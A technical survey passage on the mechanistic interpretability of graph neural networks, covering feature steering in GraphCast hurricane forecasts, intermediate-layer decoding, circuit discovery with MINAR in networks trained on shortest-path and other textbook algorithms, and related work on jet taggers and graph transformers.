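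### What steering establishes

The experiment shows that the feature influences the output in the direction expected from its label. The weakened storms are the more informative result because they suggest that the feature's normal activity contributes to the normal forecast.

This result doesn't show what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette note that such a feature might only detect strong rotation at certain latitudes, and amplifying a rotation signal inside a hurricane would also produce a stronger hurricane. The method multiplies the existing activation, so it does nothing where the feature is zero and can only alter existing storms. Adding the direction $w$ over calm tropical ocean, or to a winter storm, would be a harder test of whether the feature represents cyclones.

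The experiment also doesn't identify a circuit. That would require knowing which earlier components activate the feature, which later ones respond to it, and how they turn it into wind and pressure. The physical checks don't provide this information either, because layers 9 to 16 and the decoder may push almost any disturbance back towards a realistic state. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether their checks measured the feature or this correction.

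### Two more features and seven storms

GraphCast tends to underpredict how quickly cyclones intensify. Gu and Last asked whether they could reduce this error by amplifying two other features, one associated with rising air (convection) and one with low-level rotation (vorticity). The labels come from correlations with ERA5. If $a_0$ is the feature's usual activation at that place and season when there is no storm, they replaced the activation $a$ with

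$$a' = a + (s-1)\max(a - a_0,\ 0).$$

With $a = 5$ and $a_0 = 1$, setting $s = 0$ returns the activation to 1, and setting $s = 2$ raises it to 9. The researchers applied this change to forecasts of seven storms, at every step of each four-day forecast and within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

Returning the convection feature to its normal level reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same with the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Resetting control features that are active equally often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so there was almost no activity to remove. Changes of the same size in random directions would be a better control. Gu and Last ran this test for a group of convection features but don't report the results.

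Amplification reduced the pressure error by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity, but only when Gu and Last chose the best $s$ for each storm after seeing the outcome. The best $s$ varied widely between storms. For convection, $s = 2.5$ reduced the error for Ida by 71% but raised it for Typhoon Haishen by 164%. They therefore also chose $s$ for each storm using the other six, and compared the result with a standard statistical correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure.

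| Change to the forecast | Median error, $s$ chosen in hindsight (hPa) | Median error, method fitted on other storms (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | – | 2.3 |

Without hindsight, steering with the convection feature makes the typical forecast worse, and steering with the vorticity feature does about as well as a simple statistical correction. That correction changes only the reported pressure, though, while steering changes the whole predicted storm. All these errors are measured against ERA5, whose coarse grid makes the storms' central pressures more than 40 hPa too high, so a forecast that matched ERA5 exactly would still make the storms far too weak.

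In the forecast for Ida, doubling groups of convection or vorticity features also raised the activity of the cyclone feature, by up to 65% after two days. All of these features are in layer 8, so they cannot form a circuit in which one drives another within a single run. Instead, the change must have produced a stronger storm in the forecast, which became the input to the next step and activated the cyclone feature more.

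### When scaling a feature fails

Work on fluid simulations shows a limit of this kind of steering. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to GNNs that imitate such simulations before they were applied to GraphCast. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, then tried to correct a common fault in these networks. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, whirlpools break off behind it at regular intervals. The network predicts the right pattern, but the timing of its predictions gradually drifts.

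Scaling a feature doesn't fix this, because a rhythm usually involves two features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Suppose both are at 0.71, so the cycle is at 45° with a strength of 1. Doubling the first gives (1.41, 0.71), which moves the cycle to 27° but also raises the strength to 1.58. Rotating the pair changes the timing without changing the strength.

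Hu and colleagues therefore found pairs of this kind and rotated them by an amount that varied smoothly over time. This reduced the squared error by 26.1% with autoencoder features, 16.0% with principal components (the directions along which the states vary most) and 4.1% with the original neurons. Scaling, shifting or fixing single features either didn't help or made the error much larger. The target was the network's own forecast shifted in time, so the test didn't involve real measurements.

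### Decoding the intermediate layers

Another approach is to apply GraphCast's decoder, which converts hidden states into weather, to the states from earlier layers. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, did this with GraphCast and two weather transformers, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Decoding early states directly gives poor results, because the same information may lie along different directions in different layers. They therefore trained a "translator" for each layer, $h \mapsto Wh + c$, to bring that layer's states as close as possible to the final ones. Each translator uses the same matrix $W$ and offset $c$ at every node.

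In GraphCast, the decoded forecast improved steadily from layer to layer. Early layers made large, smooth corrections, and later layers made smaller, more detailed ones, for instance along weather fronts. Both transformers also went from coarse to fine corrections, though less steadily.

Beylich and colleagues conclude that GraphCast's encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting. When they skipped all 16 layers of message passing on the mesh, the error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The predicted changes in 500 hPa height had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the full model.

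The translator, a regression with about 263,000 parameters, may account for part of this result. It is trained on the states that the full network produces, so it can learn any regular relation between the present weather and the weather six hours later, such as the eastward drift of large waves. It can't move information between mesh nodes, so the information it needs must already be present locally, but as with any probe, the network may not have used that information by that stage. Fitting a translator to an encoder with random weights would show how much the regression achieves alone.

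Liu and colleagues found a similar progression without a translator. In each layer, they took the feature that best matched the current positions of cyclones and compared it with the cyclones' positions six hours later. The later positions were a better match than the current ones only from layer 8 on, so the states seem to shift from describing the present to describing the forecast.

Beylich and colleagues decoded forecasts from intermediate layers and measured how closely the wind in each forecast balanced the pressure differences. Patterns larger than about 1,000 km were close to balance from the start, while smaller ones became about 30% more balanced over successive layers. Much of a hurricane's structure is at the smaller scale. In the hurricane experiment, later layers could therefore have restored the balance between wind and pressure after MacMillan and Ouellette's change at layer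 8, regardless of what the cyclone feature represents.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) describes a simpler tool that needs no autoencoder. The user draws a circle on the map, and the software finds the direction along which the node states inside the circle vary most. It then maps that direction over the whole globe. For a circle around a trough of low pressure over North America, the resulting map showed paired positive and negative patches at troughs across the northern mid-latitudes. For a circle in the Sahel, it resembled a map of humidity.

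Tempest and colleagues made these matches by eye and present them as hypotheses. Humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, so a random network might show the same resemblance. They also found almost no difference between layers 4 and 16 in the neurons they examined, but they had first applied a translator meant to make earlier states look like the final ones. Neurons 360 and 464 contributed strongly to both the trough and the humidity directions, which is another reason not to label neurons individually.

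### Networks for atoms and materials

The two networks that Stepurko and Laulainen probed for properties of crystals are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) instead compared the hidden layers of four message-passing potentials to see how much they have in common: MACE-MP-0b3, PET-MAD, DPA-3.1 and UMA-S-1P1.

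For each pair, they fitted a linear map from one network's last-layer states to the other's and measured its error on 1,000 held-out atoms. They scaled the states so that an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means roughly no reconstruction. The average error was 0.66, which leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained (0.66²). Fitting a separate map to each small neighbourhood of similar atoms, which allows for curved relations, reduced the average to 0.37. States from just after message passing were somewhat more alike, with average errors of 0.54 for the single map and 0.30 for the separate maps.

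Training data made less difference than design. Four versions of MACE trained on different datasets had average errors of only 0.31 and 0.12. Slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, cite a similar pattern from a 2025 study by Edamadaka and colleagues. In that study, a measure of similarity between molecular models ranged from 0.03 to 0.55 but reached 0.85 for models with similar architectures.

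The networks may have learned the same chemistry despite these differences. Chorna and colleagues point out that the training task only weakly constrains the hidden states, so a network could store the energy along one direction and fill the others with unrelated information about the structure. A probe or dictionary fitted to one potential is therefore unlikely to work unchanged on another, although a linear map might transfer it between two versions of MACE.

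## Finding circuits in message-passing networks

The steering experiments on GraphCast showed that its features affect the forecasts, but they didn't identify a circuit. A proposed circuit is hard to check when nobody knows how the network does its task, so researchers have started with GNNs trained on textbook algorithms. For these tasks, they can compute the right output for any input and compare the network with a known procedure.

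### Bellman–Ford as message passing

The usual test case is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. In a small example, a source s is joined to node a by an edge of length 2 and to node b by an edge of length 7, and an edge of length 3 joins a and b. The algorithm starts the source at 0 and every other node at a large number, here 1,000, which stands for "not reached yet". At each step, a node adds each neighbour's value to the length of the edge between them, then takes the smallest of these sums and its own current value.

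| | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

After one step, b has the value 7 from its direct edge to the source. In the second step, the route through a gives 2 + 3 = 5, which replaces the 7.

A GNN that pools messages by taking their minimum has almost the same form:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\mathrm{up}}\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} f_{\mathrm{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

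Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge, and each node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. If $f_{\mathrm{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\mathrm{up}}$ passes on the minimum unchanged, each layer carries out one step of Bellman–Ford. The two small networks only have to learn to add and to copy, because the architecture already takes the minimum.

Researchers call this kind of match algorithmic alignment, a term from *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019). *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) informally defines a network as aligned with an algorithm if the algorithm splits into parts that the network's modules can each learn easily. The 2019 paper argued that GNNs generalize well on many reasoning tasks because those tasks resemble dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. The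 shape of the function each module must learn also matters, because ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly outside their training data, according to *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024). A module that has learned to add two small numbers therefore has a good chance of adding two large ones correctly.

Alignment makes the textbook algorithm easy to learn, but the network may still learn a different one. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) mentions a model trained on Bellman–Ford that learned to search from both ends of the path at once. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that standard message-passing networks can't learn a wide range of algorithms.

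### Why sparse training leads to this algorithm

For shortest paths, there is a proof that the right kind of training does produce Bellman–Ford. It comes from Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, who began with a one-layer network that has just five parameters:

$$h_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p\,x_u + q\,w_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big).$$

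This network carries out a step of Bellman–Ford whenever $rp = rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$. For example, with $b = c = 0$, both $p = q = r = 1$ and $p = q = 2$, $r = 1/2$ work. Nerem and colleagues proved that training on eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges, is enough to ensure these conditions. If the error at every node of the eight graphs is below $\epsilon/20$, then on any graph, however large, the output differs from the right answer by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of that answer plus $\epsilon$. The proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off, so on these small graphs the network can only be one of four linear functions, and eight examples are enough to determine the coefficients.

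A full-sized network has thousands of parameters, and many settings could fit a few small graphs without computing shortest paths in general. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty $\eta$ for each parameter that isn't zero, and worked out the smallest number of parameters that could do the job. For $K$ steps of the algorithm, $L$ message-passing layers and small networks $f_{\mathrm{agg}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{up}}$ with $m$ layers each, the minimum is

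$$mL + mK + K.$$

The first term is needed because the model gets one of the training graphs wrong unless every layer of every $f_{\mathrm{up}}$ has at least one non-zero weight. Another training graph requires $K$ of the $f_{\mathrm{agg}}$ networks to use both a neighbour's state and the edge length. Each of these networks needs one non-zero weight per layer, plus an extra one in its first layer, which takes two inputs. With two steps, two layers and two-layer small networks, the total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

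Bellman–Ford needs exactly this many parameters and makes no errors, so no network can have a lower loss. A network that reaches this minimum has so few weights that only one number per node passes from each stage to the next. It can only rescale, add and take minimums, and the remaining training graphs determine the scales. The theorem also shows that if the loss is within $\epsilon$ of this minimum, for small enough $\epsilon$ and $\eta$, every output on every graph has a relative error of at most $M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

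The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of non-zero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead (an $L_1$ penalty). On graphs of up to 200 nodes, a two-layer network had a test error of 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. When they ran each trained network three times in a row to get six steps of the algorithm, the error on random graphs of 1,000 nodes was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

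The surviving weights needn't all be 1. In the sparse solution, the first layer multiplies distances by some number and the second layer divides by it. If that number is 2, the three nodes in the example hold 0, 4 and 14 after the first layer instead of 0, 2 and 7, and the second layer computes 4/2 + 3 = 5 for b. A hidden neuron can therefore hold a multiple of the distance, and its raw value is hard to interpret without knowing that number.

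### Scoring the connections

He and colleagues trained a network in the same way, then searched it with MINAR. Each component of their model graph is a single neuron, and each of the 18,240 connections is a weight between two neurons. Circuit work on language models usually uses much larger components, such as whole attention heads.

In the three-node example, the clean output is 0, 2 and 5. The corruption described earlier sets the value of s to 1,000 and the other node values and all edge lengths to 0, so the correct output becomes 0 at every node.

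Activation patching scores a connection by cutting it and measuring the change in the output. If $\Psi$ is the network, $x$ the clean input and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that measures how far two outputs are apart, the score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Psi(x),\ \Psi^{\setminus(i,j)}(x)\big),$$

where the second term is the output without the connection. Attribution patching replaces these 18,240 separate runs with an estimate:

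$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)} = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\Psi(x), \Psi(x')\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the corrupted input, $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron $i$'s values in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient measures how fast the loss changes with neuron $j$. (EAP stands for edge attribution patching, where "edge" means a connection in the model graph.)

Gradient-based estimates can be badly wrong in a network that takes minimums. In the second step of the example, b receives a 7 from the source and a 5 from a, and the minimum is 5. Replacing the 7 with its corrupted value of 0 while holding the 5 fixed would change the result from 5 to 0. But small changes to the 7 don't affect the result, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a fully active neuron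 can have a gradient near zero even if the output depends on it.

The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG}_{(i,j)} = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\,\mathcal{L}\Big(\Psi(x),\ \Psi\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)\Big).$$

He and colleagues used $m = 20$. In the example, this means replacing the 7 with 0.35, 0.70 and so on up to 7. The gradient is 1 at the first 14 values, which are below 5, and 0 at the other six, which are above it. The average gradient is therefore 0.7, and the estimated change is −7 × 0.7 = −4.9, close to the true −5. The method takes $m$ times as long as plain attribution patching.

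As printed, neither formula includes the weight of the connection. That makes sense for language models, where a component's output usually reaches later components through a running sum. But a connection between two neurons multiplies the signal by its weight $W_{ij}$, so the estimate should contain $W_{ij}(z_i' - z_i)$. Without the weight, the formulas would give a connection with a weight of 0 the same score as one with a weight of 1 between the same two neurons.

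### Averaging, and what it can hide

MINAR averages each connection's scores over the nodes of a graph, then over all the graphs in the probing set $\mathcal{G}$, and only then takes the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{score}_{(i,j)} = \left|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{(G,G') \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{EAP}^{\,v}_{(i,j)}(G, G')\right| ,$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes in $G$ and $\mathrm{EAP}^{\,v}$ is the score at node $v$.

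The method takes the absolute value after averaging, so a connection that scores +3 at one node and −3 at another averages to 0. A connection that scores 0.1 at both nodes averages to 0.1 and ranks higher, even though its effect at each node is 30 times smaller. Taking absolute values first would give averages of 3 and 0.1. He and colleagues note that other ways of pooling could replace the mean, but the one they suggest, a sum, has the same problem.

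The corruption used for shortest paths makes some cancellation likely. The starting value rises by 1,000 at the source and falls by 1,000 at every other node, so the first factor in the score has opposite signs at the source and at the other nodes. On a graph with two nodes and equal gradients, a connection leaving the input neuron would score zero. On larger graphs the other nodes outnumber the source, which probably explains why the search still found these connections.

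### Building a connected circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring connections, but these may not form a working network. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons p and q, and one output. The connections from the input to p and q score 5 and 4, and those from p and q to the output score 1 and 3. The top two connections both lead into hidden neurons, so keeping only those leaves nothing connected to the output.

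MINAR avoids this by adding whole paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection and finds the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score. It adds that path to the circuit, moves on to the next connection not yet in the circuit, and stops after $K$ rounds. In the example, the first round adds the path through p and the second adds the path through q. The search is fast because the model graph has no loops, so a standard algorithm can find the best path in time proportional to the size of the graph.

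Every circuit built this way can run as a network by itself, but it may include weak connections, such as the one from p to the output (which scored only 1), simply because they complete a path. $K$ is the number of rounds, not connections, so a circuit with $K = 2$ can have four connections.

### The ten connections

In the shortest-path network, the search found the ten connections that Nerem and colleagues had predicted. Each step of the algorithm uses five of them: two bring in a neighbour's value and the edge length, one completes $f_{\mathrm{agg}}$, and two make up $f_{\mathrm{up}}$.

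| Network | Connections | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

The circuit did slightly better alone than the full network did, so the other connections seem to have contributed only small errors.

The last number, a loss of 21,871, is less dramatic than it looks. The loss adds up $|1 - y/\hat y|$ over the nodes, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat y$ is the network's output. If the true distance is 5, an output of 1,000 adds only 0.995 to the loss, but an output of 0.001 adds 4,999. The large loss therefore suggests that the outputs were close to zero, as we would expect after removing the only large weights, since training had pushed the rest towards zero. The result confirms that the circuit is necessary, but removing the largest weights from such a sparse network would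 almost certainly do great damage anyway.

He and colleagues also made their corrupted graphs from the test graphs, so they found and evaluated the circuit on the same graphs. Overfitting is unlikely because the circuit has only ten connections, in an arrangement that theory had predicted. Reusing the graphs would be a serious weakness if the circuit had hundreds of connections.

### A good network before a small circuit

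The network did well on large graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the ten connections couldn't yet do the task alone. Running MINAR on saved copies of the network showed the circuit shrinking as training continued.

| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

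The final circuit had appeared by about epoch 3,000 of 20,000. Studies of other networks have found "vestigial" circuits that memorize training examples and later disappear. He and colleagues argue that the extra connections here instead belonged to a circuit that already worked on new graphs, and that the $L_1$ penalty then condensed this circuit.

In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes didn't count as their own neighbours. The minimum then covered only the neighbours' offers, and $f_{\mathrm{up}}$ had to compare the best offer with the node's own value. The network learned to do this with the identity

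$$\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

If the best offer is 8 and the node's own value is 5, the ReLU gives 3 and the result is 8 − 3 = 5. If the best offer is 5 and the node's value is 8, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is still 5. In the trained network, the weights for the subtraction inside the ReLU are 0.59 and −0.61. The complete circuit had 17 connections and a loss of 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. It took much longer to reach its final form. At epoch 10,000 it still had 20 connections, and the final 17 didn't work alone until around epoch 18,000.

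A researcher who studied the network at epoch 1,000 would have had to interpret 73 connections, and could not have predicted from its accuracy that it would later become much simpler. Training for longer with a sparsity penalty therefore seems a low-effort way to make a new network easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also describes compact, readable circuits in language models whose weights were mostly forced to zero.

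### Reading reachability off the distance

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once: finding shortest distances and deciding whether each node is reachable from the source within two steps. The standard method for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source and then, at each step, marks the neighbours of every marked node, without using edge lengths. The network received a separate input for this task, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere.

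*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) had trained GNNs on this pair of algorithms and used their accuracy at predicting reachability to measure how faithfully they executed breadth-first search. The new network scored 100% on this measure on the test graphs, and its distance loss was 0.0519.

MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The reachability output was

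$$\text{output} = -0.2927\,z + 2.6463,$$

where $z$ is the value of neuron 58 in the last hidden layer, which represents the shortest distance. The network predicts "reachable" when the output is positive, so $z$ has to be below 2.6463/0.2927, or about 9.04. Nodes that the source can't reach in two steps keep a value near 1,000, far above the cut-off. The network therefore had no need to learn breadth-first search.

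The circuit alone had a distance loss of 0.0499 and a reachability accuracy of 98.31%. Removing it raised the distance loss to about 58,038 and cut the accuracy to 81.98%. Without $z$, only the positive constant 2.6463 is left in the equation, so the network classifies every node as reachable, which is correct for 81.98% of the test nodes.

The equation also implies that the network should fail on certain inputs, though He and colleagues don't report testing this. If $z = c\,d$, where $d$ is the true distance and $c$ is the neuron's unknown scale, the network should call a reachable node unreachable whenever $d$ is greater than $9.04/c$.

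Suppose $c = 1$. In the three-node example, b is at distance 5, the output is 1.18, and the prediction is correctly "reachable". If we double every edge length, b is at distance 10, the output is −0.28, and the prediction becomes "unreachable", although b still has a direct edge to the source. Breadth-first search would give the same answer both times. The distance at which the prediction fails depends on $c$, so the practical test is to keep the edges fixed, multiply all the lengths by increasing factors, and see whether the reachability prediction flips.

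The perfect test accuracy implies that few if any reachable test nodes were beyond the cut-off. The training data may explain where the cut-off lies. The longest distance in the main family of training graphs is 9, so if $c$ is close to 1, the cut-off is just above the largest distance at which the network was trained to classify nodes as reachable. The prediction is less certain for the full network than for the circuit, because the gap between 98.31% and 100% shows that the other connections somewhat affect the network's output for reachability.

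### Seven tasks in one network

The shortest-path networks are tiny and extremely sparse. He and colleagues also tried MINAR on a larger network trained on seven algorithms from CLRS-30, a benchmark based on a standard algorithms textbook. Each task has its own linear input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer GNN, which runs repeatedly until the task is finished. The researchers looked for circuits in this shared GNN, which has 99,712 connections.

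The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, the validation graphs 16 and the test graphs 80.

| Task | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search (follow one route to its end, then back up) | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra's algorithm (shortest paths) | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Prim's algorithm (cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes) | 81.2% | 48.2% |
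| Bellman–Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal disconnects the graph) | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges (edges whose removal disconnects the graph) | 78.7% | 88.2% |

The network clearly hasn't learned every algorithm, since its accuracies include figures such as 36% and 48%. For the algorithms it hasn't learned, its circuits describe whatever it does instead. Accuracy on the last two tasks was higher on the large graphs, perhaps only because the more common answer made up a larger share of the correct answers there.

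MINAR still found circuits with good characterization scores, which combine necessity and sufficiency, using a small fraction of the connections. He and colleagues then measured the overlap between circuits for different tasks. They divided the total absolute weight of the connections that two circuits share by the total for all the connections in either circuit. For example, if two circuits share a connection with a weight of 2 and each also has one of its own, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the overlap is 2/3.5, or 0.57.

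The researchers compared circuits built with $K = 500$, each containing less than 1% of the connections. The circuits for Dijkstra's, Prim's and the Bellman–Ford algorithms overlapped strongly, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The researchers had expected both groups, because the first three algorithms all use edge lengths and the standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges are based on depth-first search. They suggest that shared circuits could explain why training on related tasks together often improves performance on each.

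Similar inputs and outputs could explain the overlap more simply. For each task, the corruption sets all the input attributes to zero, and the first three tasks have the same attributes: a mark on the source, the edge lengths and each node's position in a list. Their outputs also have the same form, since each node has to point to the previous node on its route or tree. Circuits that read the same inputs and write the same kind of output would overlap even if the steps in between were different.

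In the second group, the articulation points and bridges tasks have only the list positions as input, so their circuits can contain only connections that respond to those positions. Depth-first search also uses the positions. The three circuits may therefore share connections for reading positions rather than a search procedure. Removing one task's circuit and measuring the damage to all seven tasks would be a more direct test. If Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms share a mechanism, removing the circuit for one should harm the other much more than it harms breadth-first search.

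### What patching added

In the shortest-path network, ranking connections by weight size worked as well as patching. A third method, which He and colleagues call WeightGrad, ranks each connection by the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight. It was the only method that did not find the minimal circuit, and it needed 12 connections.

On the seven-task network, however, WeightGrad did as well as the two patching methods and often better, which surprised He and colleagues. A little calculus may explain it. The gradient with respect to a weight is

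$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_v z_i^v\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j^v},$$

where $a_j^v$ is the input to neuron $j$ at node $v$. Attribution patching multiplies nearly the same gradient by $z_i' - z_i$ instead of $z_i$. If the corrupted value $z_i'$ is close to zero, the two scores are almost the same apart from their sign, which disappears when MINAR takes absolute values. The corruption for the seven-task network sets the input attributes to zero, so many of the corrupted values could well be small. If so, WeightGrad's success doesn't count against patching, but it does mean that the comparison between the two was not very informative.

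Methods that score one connection at a time can also miss connections that back each other up. For example, a neuron might output $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are signals from two other neurons, both equal to 1. Setting either signal to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both appear unimportant, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that this happens in GPT-2, where activation patching missed some components and exaggerated others because their effects depended on the rest of the network's state. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) adds that even accurate scores for individual components don't guarantee that the components together form a faithful circuit.

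He and colleagues guard against this by testing each circuit as a whole. Their case for the ten connections is strong because the circuit works alone, the network fails without it, and its size and arrangement match a theorem. The weights can also be read directly as additions and minimums. This evidence depends little on the patching scores. For the seven-task network, there is no theorem to compare with, and nobody has translated the circuits into steps of an algorithm.

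### Towards networks trained on real data

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a circuit for a message-passing network trained on real-world data such as measured molecular properties or citations. One difficulty is constructing the corrupted input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched pairs are easy to construct for templated tasks but much harder for natural ones. In a shortest-path problem, we can swap the source's value with the others and know exactly what should change, but it is less clear which numbers to change in a molecule to remove its toxicity and nothing else.

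Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It falls between textbook algorithms and real data, because researchers can check the answers but don't know in advance what procedure a GNN will learn. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) interprets GNNs trained on this problem by studying the geometry of their hidden states and comparing their behaviour with approximation algorithms that allow values between true and false, but it doesn't identify circuits.

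The work closest to a realistic application is in particle physics, although it uses simulated data. When protons collide, quarks and gluons produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know whether a quark or a gluon started each jet. *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (Budhraja, Singh and Singh, 2026) studies ParticleNet, a message-passing network whose nodes are the particles in a jet. Gluon jets tend to contain more particles, so the researchers split the network's output, a log-likelihood ratio, into the part that the number of particles alone would justify and a remainder.

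For instance, a particle count that is twice as likely for a quark jet contributes −0.69. If the network's output is +0.4, the remainder is +1.09, which means other properties of the jet outweighed the count. Among jets whose particle count favored the wrong class, this remainder allowed the network to classify 20–34% correctly. When the researchers then spread the particles further apart without changing their number, the network rated the jets as more gluon-like. These experiments show what the output depends on, but not which neurons compute it.

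ParticleNet's design would also make patching harder. After each block of layers, it rebuilds the graph by connecting every particle to the 16 others with the most similar hidden states. Changing a neuron's value could therefore change which particles are connected. Attribution patching would miss the effect of this discrete change because it relies on gradients, which don't capture it.

The closest result to a circuit on a task like this comes from a transformer. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small Particle Transformer trained to recognize simulated jets from top quarks. In this model, every particle can attend to every other. Keeping six of its attention heads preserved 97.3% of the full model's AUC. This figure makes the six heads look more complete than they are, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would preserve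 at least half. The six heads also ranked at the 96th percentile of randomly chosen sets of six, so about one random set in 25 did at least as well.

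## Finding circuits in transformers that read graphs

In a message-passing network, the edges determine which nodes exchange messages. The transformers in this section instead receive the edges as input data, and any node can attend to any other. They therefore have to learn how to use the edges during training, and more than one method may work.

A proof can show that a transformer that reads graphs would carry out an algorithm under some setting of its weights, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether training produces those weights.

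### Ways to give a transformer a graph

*TokenGT*, introduced in *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (2022), gives every node and edge its own token. It assigns each node an identifier, a vector perpendicular to the identifiers of all other nodes. Each edge's token contains the identifiers of the two nodes the edge joins. The dot product of two different identifiers is zero, so an attention head can match an edge with its two nodes and ignore all others. The paper proves that a transformer with these tokens can be more expressive than any message-passing GNN.

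Another format is a matrix in which each node's row records its edges. A third is text, such as "1 2, 2 3, 3 4" for the four-node path from earlier sections.

In *Lost in Tokenization*, Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a shallow transformer can do some computations with one input format but must be much deeper to do them with another. Tokens built from random walks lose information however long the walks are, so in general the graph can't be recovered from them. Tokens built from Laplacian eigenvectors lose nothing, but they are ill-conditioned for local tasks, meaning small errors in the input can cause large errors in the answer. A claim that transformers can run some algorithm on graphs is therefore incomplete without the input format.

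### Electric flow by hand-written weights

*Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (Cheng, Carin and Sra, 2024) gives explicit weights that make a transformer run several graph algorithms. The main example treats each edge as a resistor. Current enters at some nodes and leaves at others, and the task is to find the voltage at every node. The same calculation gives the effective resistance between nodes, which some graph transformers use as a positional encoding.

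The only information about the graph is the incidence matrix $B$, which has a row for each node and a column for each edge. If all resistances are 1, an edge's column contains 1 at one end, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is $\Delta = BB^\top$, and the voltages $\phi$ satisfy $\Delta\phi = \psi$, where $\psi$ lists the current entering each node.

Their transformer is linear, meaning that it has no softmax and no small network after the attention. Suppose the queries and keys both copy a node's row of $B$. The attention score for nodes $i$ and $j$ is then the dot product of their rows, which is exactly $\Delta_{ij}$. It equals the number of neighbours when $i = j$, −1 when the nodes are neighbours, and 0 otherwise. If the values copy the current estimate of the voltages, a layer can compute

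$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \delta\,(\Delta\phi - \psi),$$

which is one step of gradient descent with step size $\delta$. The weights are simple: each matrix has one block that is a multiple of the identity, and zeros everywhere else.

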